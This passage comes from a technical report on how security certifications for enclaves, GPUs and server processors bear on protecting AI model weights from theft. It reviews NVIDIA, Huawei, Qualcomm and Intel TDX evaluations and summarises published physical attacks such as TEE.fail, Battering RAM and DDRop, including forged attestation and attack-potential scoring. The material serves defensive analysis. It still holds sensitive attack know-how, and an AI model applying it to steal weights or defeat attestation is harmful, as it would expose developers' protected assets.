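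Only the security safeguards criterion is plainly about attacks. The core technologies criterion appears to concern how far the Chinese developer controls its own design, and the long-term sustainability criterion appears to concern whether it can keep making and supporting the chip. DIGITIMES likewise places the results within a wider effort towards "supply chain autonomy, security mechanisms, and controllability", two of which are about dependence on foreigners.

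These criteria have some bearing on theft. Ruiloba Portilla counts the insertion of malicious hardware or software among the risks of a global supply chain, and a chip with a hidden function could leak weights even if its documented protections were good. A Chinese agency that suspects American suppliers of building in such functions gains some assurance from knowing that a chip is domestic. A developer that can keep maintaining its product is also better able to fix security flaws. But an entirely Chinese chip with guaranteed supplies can still let anyone who controls the hypervisor read its memory.

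The list matters mostly for sales. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* (2026) describes it as a de facto catalogue for government agencies, large state-owned companies and others covered by Xinchuang, China's long campaign to replace Western technology in sensitive systems. Li's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (2026) calls the certification a passport into critical sectors. Chinese firms supplied 41% of the AI chips for servers in China in 2025, so being listed could help a chipmaker win some of the rest.

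Absence from the list is weak evidence of poor security. Cambricon, one of China's best-known AI chip makers, is missing, as are Enflame and Baidu's Kunlunxin. Yet officials had added Cambricon and Huawei to a separate Xinchuang procurement list five months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware, an anonymous source told the South China Morning Post that companies choose whether to submit their chips. A missing maker may therefore have failed or never applied.

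A place on the list is also hard to interpret. The chips had to pass tests under the "Anke V3.0" requirements ("Anke" is short for the Chinese for "secure and reliable"). The published summaries of the criteria don't mention attack potential, cloud operators as possible attackers or tests of memory isolation. They also identify the chips only by name. Huawei has sold several generations of hardware under the Ascend 910 name, including the 910B and 910C. A Common Criteria certificate would have to specify which of them the laboratory examined and with what firmware.

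Buyers will differ in how much they trust the evaluators. A Chinese ministry has reason to trust its own government's experts, but a foreign AI company has much less reason to if it thinks Chinese intelligence is likely to try to steal its weights. A Chinese company might likewise hesitate to rely on a validation from NIST.

### Two thefts under each scheme

Considering how every scheme handles the same two thefts shows their practical differences. In the first, an attacker who controls the hypervisor uses the register flaw to copy weights out of the X1. In the second, a technician opens the package and reads the memory with probes.

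| Scheme | Hypervisor uses the register flaw | Technician probes the memory |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | No requirement to isolate weights, only keys | Visible marks at Level 2, probable damage at Level 3, if the memory is inside the boundary |
| SESIP | Covered if the maker claims isolation; the level sets how hard testers try | Covered only if the maker claims physical resistance |
| PSA Certified | Covers the root of trust, not the memory for weights | Level 3 includes physical attacks, but on the root of trust |
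| S.A.F.E. | Reviewers may find it if the fault is in firmware | Largely outside a firmware review |
| China's assessment | Possibly part of "security safeguards"; no published detail | Possibly part of "security safeguards"; no published detail |

A SESIP evaluation at level 3 or above, with isolation and physical resistance claimed for the whole package, would give an owner of weights the most direct evidence of the five. Makers have more reason to seek FIPS validation, which American agencies require, or a place on the "secure and reliable" list, from which Chinese agencies buy.

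## Common Criteria certificates held by enclaves and accelerators

NVIDIA received a Common Criteria certificate for software used in vehicles five months before it obtained its FIPS validation for the H100. The certificate is at EAL4+ and covers keeping virtual machines apart. A salesperson could truthfully cite it to a buyer of data-centre GPUs without mentioning vehicles, so its scope is worth checking.

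### NVIDIA's hypervisor for vehicles

NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software, version 6.0.9.3.1, is a hypervisor for vehicle computers. The target of evaluation consists of four files, which contain the hypervisor's kernel, a helper program for each virtual machine, a program that manages state changes, and a configuration table (Brown, 2026, *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*). The Dutch scheme certified the product on 19 February 2026 at EAL4 with ALC_FLR.1, which adds a basic procedure for fixing reported flaws. The sec-certs record, *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, gives the vulnerability analysis level as AVA_VAN.3 and the expiry date as 19 February 2031.

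The security target (NVIDIA, 2025) claims no protection profile. It leaves out the Orin vehicle chip that the hypervisor runs on, the firmware that starts the hypervisor, and the software in the chip's "secure world", an isolated mode of Arm processors. NVIDIA assumes that the hardware works correctly and is physically secure, that this firmware and software cannot be used in an attack, and that its own developers have not planted a backdoor. The threats it lists come from outsiders with Enhanced-Basic attack potential who exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or a virtual machine, or get hostile code into an application.

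The evaluators repeated NVIDIA's complete test plan and added a few tests. They then spent three weeks attacking the product, with one week each on badly formed input, hidden functions, and failures to check that data is authentic. They attacked only the software, "under emulator conditions", and found no exploitable vulnerability. They did not rate the strength of the cryptography.

A small error in Brown's report shows why a buyer should also read the security target. The report states that the evaluation found no threats that the product's own functions fail to counter. The next sentence, apparently left in by mistake, tells the report's author to keep that statement only if no assumptions about the surroundings help to counter threats. NVIDIA's security target relies on several assumptions about the surroundings, so the statement probably should have been deleted.

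The certificate gives an owner of model weights very little information about a data-centre GPU. None of the four files is for an H100, and the hardware they run on is outside the evaluation. The Orin chip has its own GPU, and the hypervisor configures a protection unit in the chip to limit which memory that GPU can reach. The laboratory could check that the hypervisor configures the unit properly but had to assume that the unit itself works.

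The certificate also gives no assurance against a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor, because the hypervisor in a vehicle is assumed to be trustworthy. The H100's confidential mode is designed for a hostile hypervisor.

NVIDIA wrote the first draft of the security target in August 2024, eighteen months before the certificate was issued, and changed the product version during that time. Evaluating a data-centre GPU and its driver would involve much more hardware and software, so it could easily take longer.

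### Enclaves in phones and embedded chips

Several companies have obtained evaluations of enclaves for phones and embedded devices, or of security processors in the same chips. The entries in the table come from public certification records, except the one for TrustKernel's product, which is based only on the company's announcement.

| Product | Date | Assurance level | Vulnerability analysis | Protection profile |
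|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei iTrustee 3.0 on the Kirin 980 phone chip | 2020 | EAL2+ | AVA_TEE.2 | GlobalPlatform TEE, version 1.2.1 |
| MediaTek M-TEE hypervisor isolation platform 1.0 | 2 January 2023 | EAL3+ | AVA_VAN.2 | None |
| T-Head Xuantie TEE 1.0 on the TH1520 chip | 4 April 2024 | GlobalPlatform's own scheme | AVA_VAN_AP.3 | GlobalPlatform TEE, version 1.3 |
| TrustKernel TEE OS 2.0 | Announced 31 December 2025 | EAL4+ | Not announced | Not announced |
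| Qualcomm SPU300 9.0 in the Snapdragon 8 Gen 5 phone chip | 9 January 2026 | EAL5+ | AVA_VAN.5 | PP-0084 |

The French certificate for iTrustee, Huawei's operating system for enclaves, is listed in sec-certs. It follows GlobalPlatform's protection profile for phones, which was not written for model weights that move between chips.

T-Head's certificate is the most precise about what the laboratory examined. GlobalPlatform's *Certificate of Security Evaluation Xuantie TEE version 1.0* (2024) identifies the chip, its fixed start-up code, the bootloader, the firmware and the enclave's operating system, each with a cryptographic fingerprint. The evaluation therefore covers the hardware, unlike NVIDIA's. The laboratory examined functions including isolation from the main operating system, protection against installing older firmware, and disabled debugging. The evaluation excludes peripheral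 devices, so it would also exclude a separate accelerator attached to the chip.

GlobalPlatform issued the TH1520 certificate under its own scheme, so it is not a Common Criteria certificate, although the evaluation used a Common Criteria profile. AVA_VAN_AP.3 is not the same as AVA_VAN.3 in the standard catalogue. GlobalPlatform can revoke the certificate at any time and warns that "no third party should rely solely on this Certification". T-Head also makes two of the accelerators on China's "secure and reliable" list, but those are different chips and the certificate does not cover them.

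TrustKernel (2025) announced that its enclave operating system had achieved EAL4+ and that customers had deployed it on more than a billion phones, connected devices and vehicles. The certification claim is much harder to check because the announcement gives no certificate number, certification scheme, hardware platform or explanation of the plus sign. A buyer would have to ask for the certificate before relying on the claim.

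MediaTek's evaluation was less demanding than NVIDIA's. The sec-certs record lists assumptions such as A.PLATFORM_INTEGRITY and A.NON_MALICIOUS_USER, whose names suggest that the laboratory trusted the underlying platform and did not consider attacks by the user. A weight owner who distrusts a cloud operator would want an evaluation that treats both the platform and the user as potentially hostile.

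Qualcomm's product has the strongest certificate of the five. It is a small security processor inside a phone's main chip. Sec-certs' *Qualcomm Secure Processor Unit SPU300* records that a Dutch laboratory evaluated it against PP-0084, the option suggested earlier for the X1's security processor. The certificate shows that such a processor can pass while inside a far larger chip, which would be a useful precedent for protecting an accelerator's attestation key. However, the certificate does not cover the rest of the Snapdragon, where an AI model would run.

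### Huawei's kernel and the claim for Kunpeng servers

Huawei's *Benefits*, a page about the enclave kit for servers with its Arm-based Kunpeng processors, advertises "Common Criteria EAL4+ certification" but does not name a certificate, a version or a processor. These servers could hold model weights, as the kit offers up to 128 gigabytes of protected memory, compared with the 80 gigabytes on an H100.

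Huawei's *Kunpeng BoostKit for Confidential Computing TrustZone Kit* states that the enclave's whole operating system, iTrustee, is certified at EAL4+ and its kernel at EAL6+, so the two levels have to be traced separately.

The kernel is presumably HongMeng, which sec-certs lists with a Dutch certificate at EAL6 with ALC_FLR.1. *Huawei Achieves EAL6+ ISO/IEC 15408 Standard* (Cox, 2023) reported the award in August 2023. EAL6 includes AVA_VAN.5, so this is one of the highest levels that any product in this section has reached. The security target, *Huawei HongMeng Kernel Common Criteria Evaluation ST* (Liu, Wang and Pu, 2023), gives the version as V100R006C00SPC020B030 and the hardware as the Kirin 9000, a chip for Huawei's Mate and P series phones.

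HongMeng's narrow certification boundary contains a microkernel, a deliberately small program that shares out memory and processor time and controls communication between other programs. The file system, most device drivers, the bootloader, Arm's firmware and the chip are outside it. Liu and colleagues list only two threats, unauthorised access and queue skipping, in which a program apparently gets processor time ahead of its turn. A kernel this small can be modelled formally, which helps to explain the high EAL. The AVA_VAN.5 rating does not apply to the chip, and even on the phone, the certificate would give no assurance against someone reading the memory chips.

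Huawei's EAL4+ claim probably refers to a French certificate from 2021, ANSSI-CC-2021/48, which the sec-certs data list for iTrustee 5.0 at EAL4 with ALC_FLR.1. The year matches, because Huawei's *Privacy and Security Certifications*, on its consumer website, dates iTrustee's EAL4+ certificate to 11 November 2021. Another possible source is a Dutch record in sec-certs from December 2019, NSCIB-CC-19-0016828, which has a security target for the same version of iTrustee.

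Neither of these certificates has a confirmed link to Kunpeng hardware. The certificates for iTrustee 3.0 and HongMeng both name phone chips, and Huawei advertises the 2021 certificate to consumers. An owner of weights should therefore check whether the security target lists a Kunpeng processor as required hardware. If it lists only a Kirin chip, the evaluation covered iTrustee on a phone, and the certificate does not apply to the server version.

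Even a certificate that named Kunpeng might cover the wrong technology. Huawei (2025), a white paper on the company's computing products, describes confidential computing on Kunpeng with virtCCA and Arm's CCA, which are designed for whole virtual machines, but the advertised certificates are for the older TrustZone kit. The white paper also claims that an enclave in the Ascend NPU, Huawei's AI accelerator, keeps model weights safe from malicious administrators. A certificate for iTrustee on the main processor would not be evidence for that claim.

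Huawei also states that the core boot firmware, built-in security module and management controller in its Kunpeng servers have passed evaluations at EAL4+ or EAL5+. If the certificates cover the right versions, they would be evidence for the root of trust and the firmware checks, but not that the enclave isolates weights once the server is running.

### The search for certificates from Intel, AMD and others

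Model developers who rent servers are more likely to encounter Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP than a phone enclave. Web searches on 4 December 2026 found no Common Criteria certificate for TDX or for the AMD Secure Processor, which manages the encryption keys for SEV-SNP. The search for TDX did return several security reviews.

These results are weak evidence that no such certificates exist. Each came from a single web search, not a check of every national list of certified products, and the search could have missed a certificate under an unexpected name. The second search was for AMD's processor, so it could also have missed a certificate for SEV-SNP as a whole, which might not mention that processor in its title.

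The search for AMD's processor turned up a February 2026 lead that was actually for the Qualcomm SPU300, which is unrelated to AMD or servers. The confusion probably arose because Qualcomm calls its product a "Secure Processor Unit", a name similar to AMD's. According to sec-certs, the certificate took effect on 9 January 2026, and the certification report file is dated 15 February.

The searches did not cover Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), Amazon's Nitro system for isolating virtual machines, or IBM's mainframe partitioning and Secure Execution enclaves. They also did not cover data-centre GPUs, NPUs or Google's AI accelerators (TPUs). Any of these may therefore have a Common Criteria certificate that is not listed here.

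A buyer can check whether a particular product is certified by asking the maker for a certificate number and looking it up in the official list. The buyer can then check whether the security target lists the server's operator as an attacker. This matters especially for partitioning products, which may protect virtual machines only from one another, as NVIDIA's vehicle hypervisor does.

### Google's review of Intel TDX 1.5

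Intel has instead offered published outside reviews of TDX. The most recent is *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, which rents out virtual machines protected by TDX. The team examined version 1.5 of the TDX Module, the software between the hypervisor and the confidential virtual machines.

The module runs in reserved memory that the hypervisor can't read. The hypervisor must go through the module to create, run or move a confidential virtual machine, and the module also programs the key that encrypts that machine's memory. A mistake in the module can therefore expose model weights even if the encryption is sound.

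Version 1.5 lets a cloud operator move a running confidential virtual machine to another server, for example before replacing hardware. With an ordinary virtual machine, the two hypervisors simply copy the memory. With TDX they must not see it, so the process is more complicated:

1. A helper virtual machine on each server examines the attestation evidence and checks it against a policy. The helpers exchange encryption keys.
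2. The module on the first server encrypts the memory in bundles, and the hypervisors carry the bundles to the second server. The virtual machine may keep running and changing its memory during this time, so some of it has to be sent again.
3. The virtual machine stops while the rest of its state crosses.
4. It resumes on the second server. Some memory can still arrive later, but the first copy must never run again.

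The hypervisor can interrupt some of the import steps and resume them later, so the module has to save its unfinished work and check that no other import has taken place in the meantime. This gives an attacker more opportunities than starting a virtual machine does. Migration and support for virtual machines nested inside confidential ones account for some of the 34,862 lines of code added to the module since version 1.0.

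The review took place in the second and third quarters of 2025. Intel supplied documentation and source code, and the team had a real TDX machine for trying attacks. The team concentrated on functions that had changed since version 1.0 and wrote a Python toolkit to test unusual sequences of requests. Automated code scanners found little. The team also used Google's Gemini model to analyse the code and Google's NotebookLM to navigate the specifications.

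Swidowski and colleagues found five vulnerabilities. One let a malicious hypervisor fully compromise a confidential virtual machine, presumably including any weights inside it. The other four let a malicious hypervisor or confidential virtual machine read secret TDX Module memory. The team also found weaknesses and bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Unless the report states otherwise, the flaws were in the latest production release at the time, so customers could have been relying on the affected software.

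Intel told the team that it had fixed all five flaws by the time the report came out in February 2026. The fixed versions are 1.5.24 or 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the processor. Google reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws against customers of its confidential virtual machines, but it could only speak for its own cloud.

The review left out several things that an owner of weights would care about. The team did not examine the enclave that signs attestation reports for remote parties, the code of the host and guest operating systems, or side-channel attacks that reveal which memory a virtual machine uses. It excluded the helper virtual machine for migration because it was not considered ready. The source code of MCHECK, which checks the processor's configuration before TDX starts, was unavailable for review. Swidowski and colleagues describe MCHECK as undocumented and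 complex.

An earlier review, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), examined version 1.0 for Google. Intel and Microsoft then spent several months reviewing the design and code of version 1.5 before its release, finishing with a joint hackathon, and also found vulnerabilities. Google's team still found five more afterwards, so the last review may also have missed some.

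### How the review differs from a certification

A certification of TDX would have started from a security target and tested every function that Intel claimed, including old and routine ones. Google's team could spend most of its time on new code, where it expected to find mistakes. Google's approach is sensible for finding serious flaws quickly, but it gives a buyer less evidence about the parts that received little attention.

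An evaluation at EAL4 or above would also have required Intel either to give the laboratory MCHECK's source code or to leave MCHECK outside the evaluation boundary. Buyers might have disliked the exclusion, but they could at least have seen it.

No certification body supervised Google's work or decided whether TDX had passed. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Intel sells the processors and Google sells access to them. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the project, describes it as a collaboration to strengthen TDX. The companies' commercial interests are a reason for caution about what they chose to leave out, but not for doubting the findings, since neither gains much from inventing a flaw that defeats its own product.

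Google's review of TDX discloses much more than a typical certification. Google published 84 pages with technical details of the flaws, so an engineer can study them and look for similar ones. Brown's public report on NVIDIA's hypervisor has 11 pages, and the laboratory's detailed findings are confidential.

Evaluators found no exploitable vulnerabilities in NVIDIA's hypervisor and Google found five in TDX, but these results don't show that NVIDIA's hypervisor is more secure. The evaluators tested a different kind of product for three weeks against Enhanced-Basic attackers, while Google's specialists worked over two quarters and assumed a hostile hypervisor. A longer search against a stronger attacker will usually find more vulnerabilities, so a clean result depends as much on the search as on the product.

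The TDX review is also easier to act on than most certificates. Intel gives the module and other trusted components security version numbers, which appear in attestation reports, so an owner's verifier can reject any server whose numbers predate the fixes.

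## Physical attacks and flaws found after certification

Checking firmware versions does not protect an owner against a forged attestation report. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted the key used to sign such reports from an Intel server whose status was fully trusted and up to date. They needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. Intel and AMD replied that their products' protection does not cover attacks of this kind.

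Makers of smart cards and similar security chips claim that their products resist physical attacks, and laboratories test that claim. Researchers have still found serious flaws in certified chips, including one that went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A server processor stores most of an enclave's data, encrypted, in memory modules that plug into the motherboard. An attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot, then record or alter the signals that pass through it. In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) could see which memory addresses an Intel SGX enclave used because the processor did not encrypt them. For years such attacks looked too expensive to worry about. Chuang and colleagues trace an equipment estimate of around $170,000 to the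 2019 paper and consider it far too high.

Server enclaves also have weaker memory encryption than earlier PC enclaves. SGX on PCs could detect altered or replayed data, but it supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. To support 1 terabyte on servers, Intel dropped those protections and adopted deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who has worked out what a ciphertext stands for can recognise that data when it appears at the same address again.

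Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used this weakness in WireTap, an attack on SGX. Battering RAM, an attack by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses lead to the same memory, so the attacker can read and write an enclave's data. The interposer costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven. Battering RAM improves on BadRAM, which needed one-time access to a memory module and cost about $10 (De Meulemeester and Wilke, *BadRAM*, 2025). AMD responded by adding a check for duplicate addresses at startup, which Intel's server enclaves already had. Battering RAM evades the check because its interposer creates the duplicates after startup.

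TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the newer generation of server memory. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) disclosed an attack on DDR5 that discards new data on its way to memory, so the processor keeps using the old data. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot detect that it is out of date. The interposer used in the attack costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

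| Attack | Systems | What the researchers could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX on third-generation Intel Xeon, DDR4 | Read and write access to enclave memory, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX and TDX on fifth-generation Xeon, SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 EPYC, DDR5 | Intel's attestation key from a single signing operation; signing keys inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
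| DDRop (2026) | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, DDR5 | Control of TDX virtual machines and forged TDX reports; more limited effects on AMD |

The DDR5 attacks require changes to the server's operating system as well as an interposer. Chuang and colleagues modified the operating system to send the data they wanted to the one memory channel they could observe. A cloud operator already controls this software, but a burglar would have to break into it. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, which is short enough to pass for routine maintenance.

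### The effect on GPU attestation

TEE.fail describes an attack on dstack, a kit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX virtual machines, some with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. The attack used the stolen Intel key to forge the processor's half of the evidence. For the GPU's half, it did not break into a GPU but presented a report from one in a different computer as if it came from the attacker's machine. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any enclave.

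Such an attack could expose model weights, because a key service that received a valid processor report and a genuine GPU report would release the decryption key to an ordinary machine, whose operator could then copy the weights. This could happen even with every GPU working correctly. A GPU's report shows that a real GPU signed it, but the weights' owner relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is the one attached.

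A certificate for the fictional X1 would also remain accurate, because its security target assumes that the processor's enclave works. The owner could reduce the risk by using the most restrictive design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. A forged processor report should then be of little use to the thief, provided the key service itself checks the accelerator's identity.

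### The makers' replies and AMD's bulletin SB-3033

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by citing a 2021 publication in which it had said that its memory encryption gives limited protection against physical attackers. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It recommended a stricter encryption mode, available on newer Xeon processors, as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position after *TEE.fail* (2025) extended the research to newer processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption in existing chips.

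AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a report from several of the researchers behind BadRAM and Battering RAM.

AMD's bulletin SB-3033, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), covers a flaw that AMD fixed despite placing it outside its threat model. Researchers had found that an attacker with physical access might be able to run their own code on the AMD Security Processor, which signs SEV-SNP's attestation reports. AMD released new firmware for four series of EPYC server processors in November and December 2025 and published the bulletin in August 2026. AMD probably treated this flaw differently from the memory-bus attacks because firmware could fix it.

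A Common Criteria evaluation that excluded physical attackers would give the maker no reason to fix either kind of flaw. The buyer would have to rely on the maker choosing to do more than it had promised.

Owners may also struggle to tell whether a server has the fix. AMD notes that the new package for the EPYC 7003 series (Milan) left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that compared only bootloader versions would miss the difference. The bulletin lists a separate bit in the platform information, presumably so that a verifier can recognise fixed machines.

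AMD credits the report to Muyan Shen, who published a separate attack on Milan in May 2026. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the chip's root secret entirely through software. The chip derives its attestation keys from that secret, so anyone who has it can forge an attestation report for any firmware version. Shen and Qin started from a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without technical details. They could still use it because an attacker who controls the server can reinstall old firmware.

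An earlier attack extracted Milan's root secret by disturbing the processor's voltage, which typically requires opening the server. An evaluation that left out physical attackers could therefore have concluded that the secret was safe. Shen and Qin obtained the same secret without opening the server. They demonstrated their attack only on Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP, so later chips may resist it.

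### Scoring the TEE.fail attack

The attack-potential table shows how a laboratory might treat TEE.fail if a security target included physical attackers. In this example, the thief wants to forge an attestation report so that an owner's key service releases the key to the weights. The points are from version 3.1 of the methodology, and the judgements are illustrative.

- **Time:** the thief needs up to a month to build the interposer and adapt the published method (4 points).
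- **Expertise:** Chuang and colleagues say that hobbyists can build the interposer with tweezers and a soldering iron, which suggests a proficient attacker (3). Changing the operating system and recognising a key in encrypted traffic are harder, so an expert seems the better choice (6).
- **Knowledge:** the researchers published their method, and anyone can study a server they have bought (0).
- **Equipment:** an outdated logic analyser from the second-hand market and a home-made interposer count as specialised (4).

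The window of opportunity depends on which servers the owner accepts. If the key service trusts any genuine, up-to-date Intel processor, the thief can buy one, extract its key at home and use the key to sign false reports for an unprotected machine. The key service accepts these reports because they appear to come from the thief's own processor. The thief never has to enter the data centre, so access adds nothing to the attack's score. If the owner accepts only particular processors in a particular building, the thief has to reach one of them.

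| Factor | Thief's own server | One short visit to the target | Several weeks of short visits | More than a month of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **14** | **15** | **21** | **27** |
| Highest level the chip can still pass | AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.3 | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.5 |

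The same processor can therefore pass AVA_VAN.3 or AVA_VAN.5 depending on how hard the laboratory thinks it is to reach. The time score rises along with the opportunity score in the last two columns because the visits take weeks. An evaluator could argue that the interposer is bespoke equipment because nobody sells it, but the three extra points would not change any of the four results.

The higher totals are hard to justify when the attacker is a dishonest technician. Evaluators score the access an attack needs, and this attack takes minutes of access. A technician with a staff pass avoids the months of waiting that guards impose on an outsider. If the security target assumes that guards keep every attacker out, evaluators score the window of opportunity as "none" and do not count the attack.

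Publication also lowers an attack's score, as it would for the register attack on the X1. Before October 2025, a team of specialists in electronics, cryptography and operating systems (8 points) might have needed nearly four months (13) to develop it on their own server (0), using public information (0) and the same equipment (4). The attack would then have scored 25 points, just enough for the processor to pass AVA_VAN.5, whereas repeating the published attack scores 14.

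### What AVA_VAN.5 would require of a server chip

To pass AVA_VAN.5 with physical attackers included, a server processor would have to withstand every attack rated below 25 points that evaluators can find. It would need memory encryption that encrypts repeated data differently each time and detects altered or replayed data. This would require storing and checking extra information for every block of memory, which takes up space and slows the machine down. De Meulemeester and Wilke name strong cryptography as a principled defence against attacks like theirs, and note that Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned it.

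Better encryption would still leave the processor itself vulnerable. According to Shen and Qin, the voltage attack that exposed Milan's root secret worked on three generations of AMD processors. Evaluators would have to try such attacks and measure power consumption and electromagnetic radiation on a chip with many cores and extensive firmware. A single weak component might be enough for the product to fail evaluation.

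Smart cards can reach AVA_VAN.5 largely because they are small. A card chip keeps its memory on the same piece of silicon as its processor, so there is no memory slot for an interposer. It performs a few short operations on small amounts of data, so its designers can slow these down, repeat them and add random variation. The card can also detect tampering with sensors and a protective mesh, then shut itself down. If it does so by mistake, replacing it costs a bank much less than losing a server in the middle of a job costs a data centre.

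The memory inside an accelerator's package is somewhere between these two cases. An H100's memory sits next to the processor die in a sealed package, with more than a thousand data connections to each stack of memory chips. There is no slot for an interposer, so none of the four memory-bus attacks transfers directly. A thief would have to open the package without destroying it, reach connections far smaller than those of a memory module, and keep the GPU running. This would probably take much more time and require bespoke equipment (7 points) and experts in several fields (8 points), together five points more than the TEE.fail attack scores for the same two factors.

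De Meulemeester and Wilke list such "highly integrated memory" as their other principled defence, although it is inflexible and limits memory capacity. However, the H100's memory is unencrypted, so an attacker who read it would get the weights directly, whereas the interposer attacks must first overcome encryption. A claim of AVA_VAN.5 for an accelerator would need supporting test results for the package, since the absence of published attacks may only mean that few people have had the equipment and the motive to try.

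A thief may also not need to open the package. When weights pass through the processor's enclave, they are held decrypted inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory is in ordinary modules that an interposer can reach.

### Assuming a guarded site

The makers have a reasonable argument for leaving physical protection to the data centre. Strong memory encryption would reduce speed or capacity for every customer, including those who run servers in their own buildings. A physical attacker normally has to visit each machine, risks being seen and leaves a device behind. Large operators employ guards, record who enters and would lose customers if a theft became public. Intel advises anyone who relies on its attestation to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

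TEE.fail weakens the argument that an attacker must visit each machine, because a key taken from one server anywhere can deceive every owner who accepts any genuine processor. Owners can guard against this by accepting only known machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to verify the location of their hardware or keep lists of approved processors. Intel notes that operators can use the certificates they hold to show which platforms they control. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the related problem of assuring customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre.

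These measures keep out a stranger with a server at home, but not the operator of the data centre, who has the approved processor, controls its software, employs the guards and keeps the security recordings. The operator could fit an interposer in minutes, and no one else would be in a position to notice. Proof that the server is in the operator's building doesn't protect against this attack, because the operator would carry it out there.

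Chuang and colleagues describe this mismatch among blockchain users. Manufacturers design server enclaves for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security, but many applications use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator. A model developer who rents servers but wants to keep its weights from the cloud company is in the same position.

The guarded-site assumption can still suit a tenant that suspects the operator's administrators of carelessness or opportunism but trusts the operator to control access. A developer that suspects the operator itself, or a government able to compel it, should assume the certificate does not cover physical theft. The developer could rent a locked cage and have its own staff handle the servers and inspect the memory slots, or keep its most valuable weights out of rented buildings.

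### ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK

A laboratory can miss a flaw even when its evaluation covers the attack that exploits it. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described ROCA, a flaw in a software library that the German chip maker Infineon supplied for its security chips. The library generated RSA keys, which come in public and private pairs, using a shortcut that left a mathematical pattern in them. Anyone with the public key could use the pattern to calculate the private one. The researchers estimated that this would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing time for a 2,048-bit key, a common length.

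The flaw had been present since at least 2012 in products with Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+ and validations under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the real number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Estonia alone had issued about 750,000 affected identity cards.

Infineon said that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had certified the function, and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. ROCA is awkward for certification because the pattern was visible in the public keys, so an attacker needs no probes, secret documents or access to the chip. Evaluators with the design were better placed than outsiders to notice the shortcut, but they may have concentrated on whether the chip leaked its keys while using them.

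In 2019, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues disclosed TPM-FAIL, a timing leak in two trusted platform modules (TPMs), the components that store a computer's keys. One was a separate STMicroelectronics chip certified at EAL4+, and the other was part of the firmware in Intel processors. The time each took to sign a message varied slightly with secret values, so an attacker who timed enough signatures could calculate the private key. With Intel's version, this took minutes on the machine itself and about five hours over a network against a VPN server. Intel had offered firmware TPMs since about 2013, so the leak could have gone unnoticed for up to six years.

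EUCLEAK is the hardest of the three to reconcile with a high assurance level. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab measured the electromagnetic radiation of a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to websites, and recovered its private key. The fault was again in an Infineon library, where the duration of a calculation depended on a secret. Roche found that it had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of vulnerability analysis. The attacker has to open the device, measure it for a few minutes and own equipment worth roughly €10,000. AVA_VAN.5 is supposed to establish resistance to this sort of attacker.

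The eighty evaluations were not independent searches, because laboratories would have seen the same library in successive chips and had good reason to spend their limited time on whatever had changed. A mistake that the first team accepted could easily survive later evaluations.

TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK both recover private keys used for ECDSA, a type of digital signature. AMD's processors sign their attestation reports with ECDSA keys, and TEE.fail also obtained Intel's key by observing a signing operation. A certified security processor inside an accelerator would perform the same operation, and a flaw in its library could let a thief impersonate every accelerator that uses that library.

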